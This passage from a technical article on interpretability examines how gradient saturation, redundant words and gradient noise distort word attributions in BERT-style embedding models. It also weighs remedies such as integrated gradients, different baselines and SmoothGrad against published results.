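| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Cosine flattens more gently. Between 0.5 and 0.99 its factor falls about sixfold, while the sigmoid's falls 25-fold.

In *AnglE-optimized Text Embeddings*, Li and Li (2023) attribute vanishing gradients in the training of embedding models, including BERT-based ones, to the flat zones of the cosine. They say that the usual training labels, 0 for dissimilar pairs and 1 for similar ones, both fall in these zones. The formula supports this only for the label 1, because the gradient is largest when the similarity is 0.

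To see what happens to the ranking of words, split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it, $v = \cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, t$, where $t$ has length one. Since $J_i^\top u = 0$ for every token,

$$g_i = \sin\theta \; J_i^\top t .$$

As with the sigmoid, the flattening alone doesn't change the ranking of the words, because the factor $\sin\theta$ is the same for all of them. But the direction $t$ depends on the pair of texts, and it becomes unstable when they are very similar. Suppose a document has the embedding $(1, 0, 0)$ and two queries have the embeddings $(0.99, 0.14, 0)$ and $(0.99, 0, 0.14)$. Both queries have a similarity of 0.99 with the document and 0.98 with each other, yet their directions $t$ are perpendicular. A word that moves the document's embedding only along the second axis can rank first for one query and score zero for the other.

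So for close matches, the gradient reflects the remaining differences between the two texts and little of what they share. Differentiating the angle $\theta$ instead of its cosine removes the factor $\sin\theta$, but the ranking stays just as unstable. The factor matters mainly when someone adds up scores over many documents, because without rescaling, the closest matches tend to count least.

### Saturation inside the network

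Flattening inside the network can affect one word but not another. For example, at the point $(2, 1)$, the inputs to $f = \min(1, x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$ contribute 1 and 0.1 to the target, but their gradients are 0 and 0.1, so the gradients rank them in the wrong order. Changing the output to log-odds or an angle wouldn't fix this.

Redundancy is a harder case. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 if two words are present, and let the target be $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, so either word is enough to make it 1. Shrikumar and colleagues build this function from a single hidden unit, $h = \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, with the output $1 - h$. At $(1, 1)$ the unit's input is $-1$, so it outputs 0 and passes no gradient back to either word.

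| Target | Point | Gradients | Drop without $x_1$ | Drop without $x_2$ | Drop without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $\min(1, x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$ | (2, 1) | 0 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (2, 1) | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing one word at a time reveals the missing contribution in $\min(1, x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$. It also works for $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where the target is zero if either word is removed but the gradient is nonzero only for the smaller input. It fails for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ in the same way the gradient does, and only removing both words together shows that they matter.

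In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) compare such cases to a firing squad, an analogy from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes it seem that neither caused the death. Edin and colleagues conclude that whether to measure the joint or individual effect depends on the causal question.

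Researchers disagree about the right scores for redundant inputs. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tests attribution methods on images with two patches, either of which is enough for the prediction, and treats crediting both as desirable. It also warns that some methods pass this test only because they credit everything, including patches that have no effect. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that scores should not reward duplicated context and should shift credit towards passages with unique information. Crediting both of two redundant words seems right for someone who wants to know what a match is about, but both should score zero for someone choosing a single word to delete.

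### Repeated words and synonyms

Real documents are often redundant. An article about heart disease may contain "heart", "cardiac" and "coronary" many times, and removing any one of them would barely change its embedding.

A simplified model without an encoder shows the effect. Suppose each copy of a word has the vector $(1, 0)$, the rest of the text has the vector $(0, 1)$, and the query's embedding is $(1, 0)$. Average pooling over $m$ copies and the rest of the text gives a similarity of $m/\sqrt{m^2 + 1}$, and the gradient at each token has length $1/(m^2 + 1)$.

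| Copies of the word | Similarity | Gradient length per token | Drop without one copy | Drop without all copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.2 | 0.187 | 0.894 |
| 3 | 0.949 | 0.1 | 0.054 | 0.949 |
| 4 | 0.970 | 0.059 | 0.021 | 0.970 |

With four copies, the word accounts for more of the similarity than with one, but each copy's gradient is about an eighth as long. The four gradient lengths add up to 0.24, less than half the score for a single mention. The word for the query's subject can therefore score higher in a document that mentions the subject once than in one that is entirely about it.

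In this model the cosine causes the flattening, so the gradient at the unrelated vector shrinks just as much. A real encoder can also saturate internally, which shrinks the gradients at the repeated words more than at the others. Removal can understate repeated words, but *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* reports that it can also inflate the credit for duplicated passages in models that generate text, because each copy is another thing the method can remove.

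### How common is it in transformers?

Attention contains a softmax, which can saturate much as the sigmoid does. If a position has attention weight $s$, the derivative of $s$ with respect to the position's own matching score is $s(1-s)$, so when one word gets almost all of a head's attention, small changes to its key barely alter the weight. Kramár and colleagues found many cases in the language model Pythia-12B where a key or query mattered but its gradient estimate was small. Recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps corrected most of the errors.

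Edin and colleagues studied redundancy within attention. Let $a_j$ be the matching score for position $j$, $s_j$ its attention weight, and $\gamma_j$ the derivative of the model's output $z$ with respect to that weight. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \neq j} s_k\,(\gamma_j - \gamma_k).$$

If all the positions with large weights hold similar content, their $\gamma$ values are nearly equal and the gradient almost vanishes. Raising one score takes weight from another position that would have supplied the same information. Edin and colleagues found this pattern in every input they examined, on average 65 to 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset. The counts depend on thresholds they chose for convenience, and all the models were generative language models.

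The words themselves can still have nonzero gradients. In their example, three positions have weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 1, and its derivative with respect to each of the first two scores is zero. But its derivative with respect to each of their values is 0.5, so multiplying the derivatives by the values divides the output equally between the two positions. The exact gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derived for a single attention layer behaves the same way, since only its attention term vanishes. In this case the gradient does better than removing one word at a time, which would show no effect.

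Redundant attention also seems to have only a modest practical effect on word scores. Edin and colleagues combined a correction for it with two other changes to the backward pass, one of which holds the layer-normalisation denominator constant. They measured how far the output fell after removing the highest-scoring tokens. Averaged over their 30 combinations of model and dataset, this measure was only 0.01 lower without the attention correction, but 0.12 lower without the layer-normalisation change. Redundancy might matter more in highly repetitive texts, which this average wouldn't show.

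Older networks could saturate much more severely. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) examines recurrent networks with known mechanisms and saturates the tanh function in one of them. Gradient times input then gives every token a score of zero. This failure is less likely in BERT's fully connected layers because they use GELU, which keeps rising for large inputs where tanh levels off. But GELU is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs, so words can still switch a unit off, as in the example with $h$.

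Some results suggest that saturation often does little harm. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) reports that gradient times input chose the same words to remove as deleting each word in turn did. This is good evidence that single words were not often saturated in the text models it studied, but it can't rule out redundancy, since both methods can miss redundant words. On images of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient times input did about as well as integrated gradients, and they inferred that saturation was uncommon there.

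The best evidence for BERT comes from the planted-word test, where the gradient norm found nearly all of the single planted words even when the target was the probability. A decisive word can evidently keep the largest gradient in an accurate BERT classifier. However, the test included no synonyms or deliberate duplicates of the planted words, so it provides little evidence about redundancy.

None of these studies measured internal saturation in a BERT-style embedding model. Randl and colleagues found that integrated gradients beat the plain gradient on both of their retrievers. Widespread saturation could explain this, but so could other differences between the two methods. A more direct test would insert a second copy of a word into a document and compare the gradient at the original word before and after. If that gradient falls much more than the gradients at unrelated words, and deleting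 both copies still lowers the similarity substantially, the fall is probably due to internal saturation and not just the flattening of the cosine.

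## Integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which averages the gradients at small steps along a path from an uninformative baseline to the real text. The average includes gradients from points where a word raised the target, even though that word's gradient can be zero at the real text.

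Let $b_i$ be the baseline vector for token $i$, and let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the gradient at that token when every token's vector has moved a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from its baseline to its real value. The score is

$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

### Why the scores add up

The main attraction of the method is completeness: the scores sum to the target's value at the text minus its value at the baseline. The proof takes two lines. Write $\varphi(\alpha) = f(b + \alpha(x - b))$ for the target along the path. By the chain rule,

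$$\varphi'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - b_i) \cdot g_i(\alpha),$$

and integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$f(x) - f(b) = \sum_i s_i .$$

In practice one replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

1. Choose a baseline vector for each token, usually leaving the special tokens as they are.
2. For $k = 1, \dots, m$, set each token's vector to $b_i + \frac{k}{m}(x_i - b_i)$, run the model, and run one backward pass from the target.
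3. Average the $m$ gradients at each token.
4. Take the dot product of that average with $x_i - b_i$.
5. Compare the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(b)$, and use more steps if they disagree.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. So the method takes tens or hundreds of times as much computation as a plain gradient.

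For example, either of two words is enough to bring the target $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ to its maximum of 1. The path from a zero baseline to $(1, 1)$ runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. Both slopes are 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so each averages 0.5 and each word scores 0.5. With only five steps, the slopes are 1 at two of the five points, so each word scores 0.4. The total is then 0.8 instead of 1, which shows that five steps are too few.

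| Target | Point | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Drop without $x_1$, without $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1) + 0.1\,x_2$ | (2, 1) | 0 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 | 1 and 0.1 |
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (2, 1) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

The last row shows a failure that completeness doesn't prevent. Both words are necessary, but $x_2$ gets the whole score because it is the smaller of the two all along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a rival method, which averages over the orders in which one could switch the features on, would give each word half the score for this function. They call a preference for either result somewhat subjective. But a score of zero for $x_1$ is misleading to someone who wants to know which words are necessary for a match.

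They also proved that among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to their wider claims of uniqueness, and it supplies new proofs under different sets of axioms. The axioms assume the baseline is already given, so none of these results help in choosing one.

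For embedding models, completeness fixes two defects of the plain gradient. The first appears when a text is compared with a fixed copy of itself. The gradient of the similarity is zero at the text but not along the path from the baseline, and the scores sum to 1 minus the baseline's similarity to the text. The second appears when a word is repeated. In the simplified model without an encoder, a document contains one or more copies of the query word and one unrelated vector. If the copies start from zero and the unrelated vector stays fixed, a single mention scores 0.707, while four mentions score 0.243 each, or 0.970 together. With the plain gradient, the summed gradient lengths were larger for the single mention.

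### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a natural baseline for a photograph, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues used zero vectors, reasoning that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors. Other candidates are the vectors of BERT's padding, mask or unknown-word tokens, and the average of all word vectors.

In a BERT-style model, baselines differ in what they remove. Replacing a word with the mask token leaves the position and segment vectors in place, so $x_i - b_i$ is the difference between two word vectors. Setting the whole input vector to zero also removes the position vector, so the token's score includes the position's contribution.

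Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues for using the mask token as the baseline. The model never trains the padding vector, so it could lie close to some word by chance, whereas pre-training uses the mask token as a stand-in for words of every kind. Enguehard tested both on BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa classifiers for three film-review datasets. One measure was comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-scoring 20% of tokens. For BERT, switching from padding to mask raised comprehensiveness from 0.235 to 0.345 on SST-2, from 0.117 to 0.302 on IMDB and from 0.201 to 0.307 on Rotten Tomatoes.

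Enguehard's log-odds measure also improved, but this is weaker evidence. Gradient times input has no baseline, yet its log-odds also changed between the two sets of results (from −0.454 to −0.263 for BERT on SST-2), so the replacement token used in the test had probably changed too.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, reached the opposite conclusion. Their model, built on RoBERTa, rates how far a text expresses agency, meaning goal-directed action. They compared zero, mask, padding and average baselines on four collections of text. The differences were small, but the mask baseline was consistently the worst. They chose the zero baseline, partly because the model's output for it was closest to zero. The two studies used different tasks and models, and their disagreement suggests that no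 baseline is best everywhere. Computing the scores under two baselines and comparing the top words shows how far a conclusion depends on the choice, and takes little more than an afternoon of computer time even for a large collection.

The baseline's output should be near zero if the scores are supposed to divide up the target's whole value. A text made of mask tokens still gets an embedding, and its cosine with a query need not be zero. If that cosine is 0.3 and the real document's is 0.8, the word scores sum to 0.5, and the remaining 0.3 is not attributed to any word.

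### The planted-word test

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* tested integrated gradients on BERT classifiers that had learned to rely on planted words. It used several baselines and differentiated either the raw score (the logit) or the probability. The table gives the range of precision across the three datasets.

| Score on BERT | One word | Word in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
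| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated, mask, logit | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Integrated, mask, probability | 0.27–0.80 | 0.27–0.37 | 0.29–0.56 |
| Integrated, padding, logit | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |

With logits, the mask baseline beat the zero baseline in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut and tied in the other two, which agrees with Enguehard. But its precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.99, and the gradient norm, with a hundredth of the computation, did better in eight combinations and equally well in one. Integrated gradients often ranked one word of a pair high and the other far down. For a word in context in IMDB's long reviews, finding both words meant reading 110 tokens down the list on average, against 2 with the norm. Using 1,000 steps instead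 of 100 made almost no difference with logits. With probabilities and the mask baseline, it raised precision for words in context, for example from 0.34 to 0.47 on IMDB.

These classifiers do not saturate much at single decisive words, so the test can show little of the advantage of integrated gradients. The method did much better in the masking test that Randl and colleagues ran on two embedding models.

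The zero baseline's results are odd. Its precision equals that of gradient times input in all nine combinations, to two decimal places, with logits and probabilities and with 100 and 1,000 steps. The average depths at which the two methods find all the planted words differ by at most one token. Scale invariance might explain this. If a token's vector goes straight into layer normalisation, multiplying it by $\alpha$ leaves the target unchanged, so its gradient must grow as the vector shrinks:

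$$g_i(\alpha) = \frac{g_i(1)}{\alpha} .$$

Averaging over $m$ steps from a zero baseline then gives

$$s_i \approx x_i \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{m}{k}\, g_i(1) = \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m\right) g_i(1) \cdot x_i .$$

The factor in brackets is 5.19 for 100 steps and 7.49 for 1,000. It is the same for every token, so integrated gradients would rank the tokens exactly as gradient times input does. The LSTM results in the same test are consistent with this explanation. The LSTM's listed layers include no normalisation, and the two methods give different results for it (0.67 against 0.35 for a word in context on IMDB, with logits).

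This remains a conjecture, because the paper describes the differentiated vectors only as "token embeddings". If those were the full input vectors, the products should be zero apart from rounding errors, and two sets of rounding errors would be unlikely to agree so closely nine times. If they were the vectors after the first normalisation, the products would be meaningful, but later layers cancel the scaling only approximately. If they were the word vectors alone, there is no reason to expect the identity, since shrinking a word vector changes its size relative to the position vector.

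Scaling BERT's whole input vectors down to zero is unwise. Completeness still holds in theory, but the target changes only within a tiny stretch next to the baseline, where the constant $\epsilon$ in the normalisation matters. For a vector with variance 0.001 and $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$, that stretch lies around $\alpha = 0.00003$, and the first of 1,000 steps, at $\alpha = 0.001$, is already past it. The computed scores would then sum to about zero instead of $f(x) - f(b)$, which the check in step 5 would detect. Aghababaei and colleagues ran this check, and their zero baseline did nearly as well on it as the mask baseline, so they probably zeroed only the word vectors or worked after the first normalisation.

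### Points that correspond to no text

A point halfway between the vectors for "good" and the padding token usually doesn't correspond to any word. Sanyal and Ren (2021) object in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that a model has learned to handle only real word vectors, so its gradients at such points may mean little. A plain gradient has a milder form of this weakness because it stays close to a real text.

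Their remedy bends the path so that it passes near real words. The algorithm first searches the word's nearest neighbours in the vocabulary for an anchor word. It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the word's value and the baseline's, so that every coordinate moves in only one direction along the path. The adjusted vector becomes a point on the path, and the search continues from the anchor. The scores still add up to $f(x) - f(b)$.

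Sanyal and Ren found that, with a padding baseline, this discretized version beat ordinary integrated gradients in eight of nine combinations of classifier and dataset. For BERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness rose from 0.237 to 0.292. It isn't clear that closeness to real words was the reason for the improvement. Sanyal and Ren tried two ways of choosing the anchor, and on BERT the one whose path stayed closer to real words had worse comprehensiveness on all three datasets.

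Enguehard then repeated the comparison with the mask baseline. Ordinary integrated gradients did better in 26 of 27 comparisons (three measures on each of the nine combinations). For BERT on SST-2, the straight path from the mask token scored 0.345 and the bent path from padding scored 0.292, so a better baseline helped more than a more realistic path.

Enguehard objects that ordinary integrated gradients moves all the words at once, which blurs the meaning of the whole sentence. Sequential integrated gradients moves one word at a time from the mask token to its real vector and keeps the others fixed. It scored better than the ordinary method on comprehensiveness in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset, including all three with BERT (0.392 against 0.345 on SST-2).

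There is something curious about this method. Applying completeness to a path on which only word $i$ moves gives

$$s_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with word } i \text{ masked}) .$$

Enguehard states this equality as a property of the method, then divides the scores by their overall length, which doesn't affect the ranking. But the right-hand side is the effect of masking one word, which can be computed without integration. At 50 steps per word, a 25-word sentence takes 1,250 forward and backward passes to approximate numbers that 26 forward passes give exactly. The method also shares a flaw with removing one word at a time. It gives both words zero for $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ at $(1, 1)$, a case that integrated gradients had fixed.

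Its good results therefore support masking words one at a time, as measured by a test that also removes words. But on the agency model, Aghababaei and colleagues found an improvement only in comprehensiveness, and only on texts of up to about ten tokens. On short tweets, the sequential method took 4.66 seconds per text, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary one.

### A flat output can have large gradients

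The usual argument for integrated gradients depends on the informative gradients dominating the average. These gradients come from the part of the path where the target output rises. Miglani and colleagues tested three image classifiers and found that these gradients often don't dominate the average.

They started from a zero baseline, took 200 steps, and used the raw score of the labelled class as the target. They split each path at the point where the target had completed 90% of its total rise. The steep part and the flat part each give a set of scores, and the two sets add up to the ordinary scores. The table shows averages, and the comparison of lengths uses 2,500 ImageNet photographs. The faithfulness rows use the same kind of measure as Randl and colleagues' masking test, but with pixels instead of tokens (higher is better).

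| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the path before the cut | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Length of flat-part scores divided by steep-part scores | 2.48 | 1.77 | 1.73 |
| Faithfulness, whole path | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Faithfulness, steep part only | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Faithfulness, flat part only | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |

In Inception-v3, the target was nearly flat over 72% of the path, yet the score vector from that part was about 2.5 times as long as the one from the steep part. With the two parts divided at 99% of the target's rise, the ratio was still 1.57. The whole-path scores were much closer to the flat part's (cosine similarity 0.88) than to the steep part's (0.63). Dropping the flat part made the scores more faithful on all three networks and less sensitive to small amounts of noise in the image.

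Completeness implies that the scores from the flat part sum to only 10% of the total rise. Individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores cancel in the sum and a flat target limits only the gradient's component in the direction of the path. For example, $f = x_1 - x_2$ is zero everywhere on the path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, but its gradient is $(1, -1)$ at every point.

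In that example the two scores, 1 and −1, are correct, and discarding the flat part of the path would lose a real opposition between two words. In a document, a word that pulls towards the query and one that pulls away could cancel in the same way. The case for cutting the path rests on faithfulness results for images. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting the target and the gradient along the path before trusting the scores. This is good advice for text as well, and it adds almost no computation, since the method computes both anyway.

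They also point out that differentiating a probability damps the flat part when the probability approaches 1, because the gradient contains the factor $p(1-p)$. This did not solve the problem on BERT, where probabilities did worse than logits in all nine combinations in the planted-word test with the mask baseline.

### Weighting the path

Several methods from 2026 keep the straight path but change how much each part of it counts. Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, average the scores over many baselines drawn from the path itself. They prove that with uniform sampling this is the same as multiplying the gradient at each point by $\alpha$:

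$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \alpha\, g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

If the gradients contain independent random noise at every point, the variance of the scores falls to a third. However, the scores also shrink, halving when the true gradient is constant along the path, which makes the noise about 15% larger relative to the score than before. The weights are also larger near the real text, where saturation occurs. For $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, each word's score drops from 0.5 to 0.125, whereas keeping only the first 90% of the rise would leave 0.45. The scores sum to the target's value at the text minus its average along the path, so they no longer satisfy ordinary completeness. Kamalov and colleagues tested the method on functions of three variables, not on text.

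In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) divide the change in the target at each step among the features. Features with larger squared gradients get larger shares, and a setting called the temperature controls how unequal the shares are. Where the target is flat, there is little change to divide, so the method addresses the problem Miglani and colleagues found. On image networks, the scores were about 47 times as stable under small disturbances as those of the next-best method, but only 0.44% better on average at ranking pixels by their effect. Part of that stability may come from the temperature, since a high enough setting gives every feature the same share whatever the input.

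Every share is positive, which would be awkward for text. A word can't get a negative score while the target is rising, and even a word that has no effect on the model's output gets a small positive score. Myana and colleagues report results only for images.

A third approach places more steps where the target changes and fewer where it is flat. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) used it on text in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, with padding tokens as the baseline. They studied cross-encoders, which are BERT models that read a query and a document together and output a relevance score. They applied the method to attention heads and units inside the network instead of to words, so their results don't show whether it improves a list of important words.

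## Noise in gradients and why averaging magnitudes does not remove it

A gradient can be misleading even when it isn't small. Sometimes a tiny change to a text's input vectors barely changes the target but greatly changes the gradient, so the word scores depend on the exact point where the gradient is computed. This sensitivity is called gradient noise, even though the same text always gives the same gradient.

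A function of one variable shows how this can happen:

$$f(x) = x + 0.001 \sin(1000x), \qquad f'(x) = 1 + \cos(1000x).$$

The sine term never moves the target by more than 0.001, yet it makes the slope vary between 0 and 2. The slope is 2 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x = 0.00314$, though the target rises by only 0.003 between those points. Over longer distances the target rises at an average rate of about 1, and the slope at a single point may be far from that.

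Under saturation, by contrast, nearby gradients are similar and all small. Averaging them cancels noise, but it can't recover a saturated word's contribution unless the average includes points outside the flat region. Scores can also differ between two training runs of the same model, but this is because the runs produce different functions, whereas gradient noise occurs within a single function.

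In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the effect on an image classifier. They gradually added random noise to a photograph's pixel values, so little that the first and last images looked identical and the classifier labelled every image in between correctly. The derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values still changed sharply. The researchers suspected that such fluctuations make gradient maps look speckled, but acknowledged that the scattered pixels in those maps might matter to the classifier.

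### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, attribute the irregularity to network depth. They built networks that turn one number into another, with 200 rectifier units per layer (a rectifier passes on positive inputs and outputs zero otherwise), and computed the slope of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted gradually from one input to the next, like a random walk, but with 24 layers it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

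Their explanation counts routes through the network. The gradient is a sum over all routes from input to output, and a route contributes only if every unit on it is switched on. Suppose each input switches on half the units in every layer, and any two inputs have a quarter of the units switched on in common. Over $L$ layers, a fraction $(1/2)^L$ of the routes is open for one input and $(1/4)^L$ for both, so the correlation between the two gradients is

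$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}.$$

A skip connection adds an always-open route past each layer. Each layer then multiplies the gradient's variance by $1 + 1 = 2$ and the covariance by $1 + \tfrac12 = \tfrac32$, so the correlation becomes $(3/4)^L$. For 12 layers that is 0.03 instead of 0.0002. If the bypassed branch also uses batch normalisation and is scaled down, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

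This gives some support to Bastings and colleagues' suggestion that skip connections make BERT's gradients less noisy. However, BERT normalises the sum of the skip connection and the layer's output, which is closer to the $(3/4)^L$ case than to the $1/\sqrt{L}$ case. The theory also describes networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Two inputs with only a quarter of their units in common are also more like two unrelated texts than a text and a slightly disturbed copy. So the theory makes noise plausible in a deep network, but we can't use it to work out how much there is in a trained BERT.

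### SmoothGrad

The remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients at many points near the input. For a text, it works on the input vectors:

1. Choose a noise level $s$ and a number of samples $K$.
2. For each sample, add an independent normal random number with standard deviation $s$ to every coordinate of every token's input vector.
3. Run the model and one backward pass from the target.
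4. Average the $K$ gradient vectors at each token.
5. Reduce the average vector to one score, for instance by taking its L2 norm.

With many samples, the average approaches the gradient of a different function, because

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x + \varepsilon)] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\,[f(x + \varepsilon)] .$$

Sarpong and Commey say the method in effect replaces $f$ with a smoothed version. In the sine example, $s = 0.003$ reduces the swing in the slope from ±1 to ±0.01, and an estimate of the smoothed slope from 50 samples has a typical error of 0.1. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) groups SmoothGrad with other methods that explain a smooth surrogate of the model. The surrogate will hide any sharp reaction the real model has to a small change.

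Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Judging the maps by eye, they saw little change beyond 50 samples. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that even for images, the method samples points outside the valid range of pixel values, and estimates the resulting "inherent noise" at up to 12.62%. That figure doesn't carry over to text because input vectors have no comparable range. NoiseGrad, one of the related methods in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), perturbs the model's weights instead. This leaves the text intact, but the gradients are averaged over altered versions of the model that were never trained.

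Layer normalisation creates two further problems in BERT. It rescales each noisy vector to variance one, so if the noise has the same variance as the vector's own coordinates, the original vector shrinks by about 30% before the first encoder layer reads it. It also makes SmoothGrad unreliable with gradient times input. For the full input vector, the product is zero at every noisy point, $(x_i + \varepsilon_i) \cdot g_i = 0$, so $x_i \cdot g_i = -\varepsilon_i \cdot g_i$. The average of the right-hand side depends on how the target curves around the text, so the score is no longer zero but still doesn't measure the word's contribution. Using the norm instead avoids this second problem.

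### Averaging vectors and averaging lengths

The order of steps 4 and 5 matters because errors cancel only if the gradient vectors are averaged before their magnitudes are taken. Text studies differ on this order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding*, average the gradient vectors and then sum the squared coordinates. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, take the norm of each noisy gradient and then average the norms. Both cite Smilkov and colleagues for the method.

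To see why, suppose that each gradient computed for a word is a true gradient $g$ plus an error $\eta$. The error has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $d$ coordinates, independently. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g + \eta \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + 2\,g \cdot \mathbb{E}[\eta] + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \eta \rVert^2 = \lVert g \rVert^2 + d\sigma^2 .$$

The middle term is zero because positive and negative errors cancel, but the last term is a sum of squares, which cannot cancel. With $d = 768$, as in BERT-base, and $\sigma = 0.01$, the last term equals 0.0768. A word whose true gradient has norm 0.1 then scores about $\sqrt{0.0868} = 0.29$, and a word with no true gradient scores about 0.28. Averaging these norms over a million documents would make both estimates more precise without changing the values they converge to.

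Averaging $K$ vectors before taking the norm divides the error variance by $K$:

| Vectors averaged before the norm | True norm 0.1 | True norm 0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.295 | 0.277 | 1.06 |
| 25 | 0.114 | 0.055 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 0.028 | 3.7 |

If every word had the same amount of noise, averaging norms would bring the scores closer together but still rank the words correctly given enough samples. Equal noise is unlikely, though, and in this example the word with no true gradient overtakes the other if its noise has a standard deviation just 7% larger. If 25 vectors are averaged before taking the norm, its noise would have to be more than twice as large.

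The same point holds for any set of $K$ gradients $g_k$ with average $\bar g$, without assumptions about the noise:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert g_k \rVert^2 = \lVert \bar g \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert g_k - \bar g \rVert^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the squared SmoothGrad score. The second is the variance of the noisy gradients, which is an attribution method called VarGrad. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) includes both methods in a benchmark on images. Averaging squared norms adds the two scores together, so a word can rank high because the target depends on it or because its gradient is erratic. VarGrad may be informative, but it is better computed separately. In the benchmark, rankings of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers, which is a reason not to borrow settings from image research.

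One can remove the bias by splitting the noisy samples into two halves, averaging the vectors in each half, and taking the dot product of the two averages. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected result is exactly $\lVert g \rVert^2$. If a word's true gradient is zero, the result will be negative about half the time, so a negative result is a sign that the word's score can't be distinguished from zero.

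Independent noise is only a model of the irregularity, but it is a good one for SmoothGrad, where the user draws the disturbances independently and the "true" gradient is that of the smoothed function. If the variance differs between coordinates, the sum of the variances replaces $d\sigma^2$.

The model is much weaker across documents, because there may be no shared $g$. If a word has gradient $(1, 0)$ in one document and $(-1, 0)$ in another, both can be correct, yet their average is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar point about averaging shattered gradients over a batch of different inputs, where no single direction summarises the batch. It therefore makes sense to average the gradient vectors over noisy copies of each text, take the norm, and only then combine the norms across documents.

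### How stable the gradients of text models are

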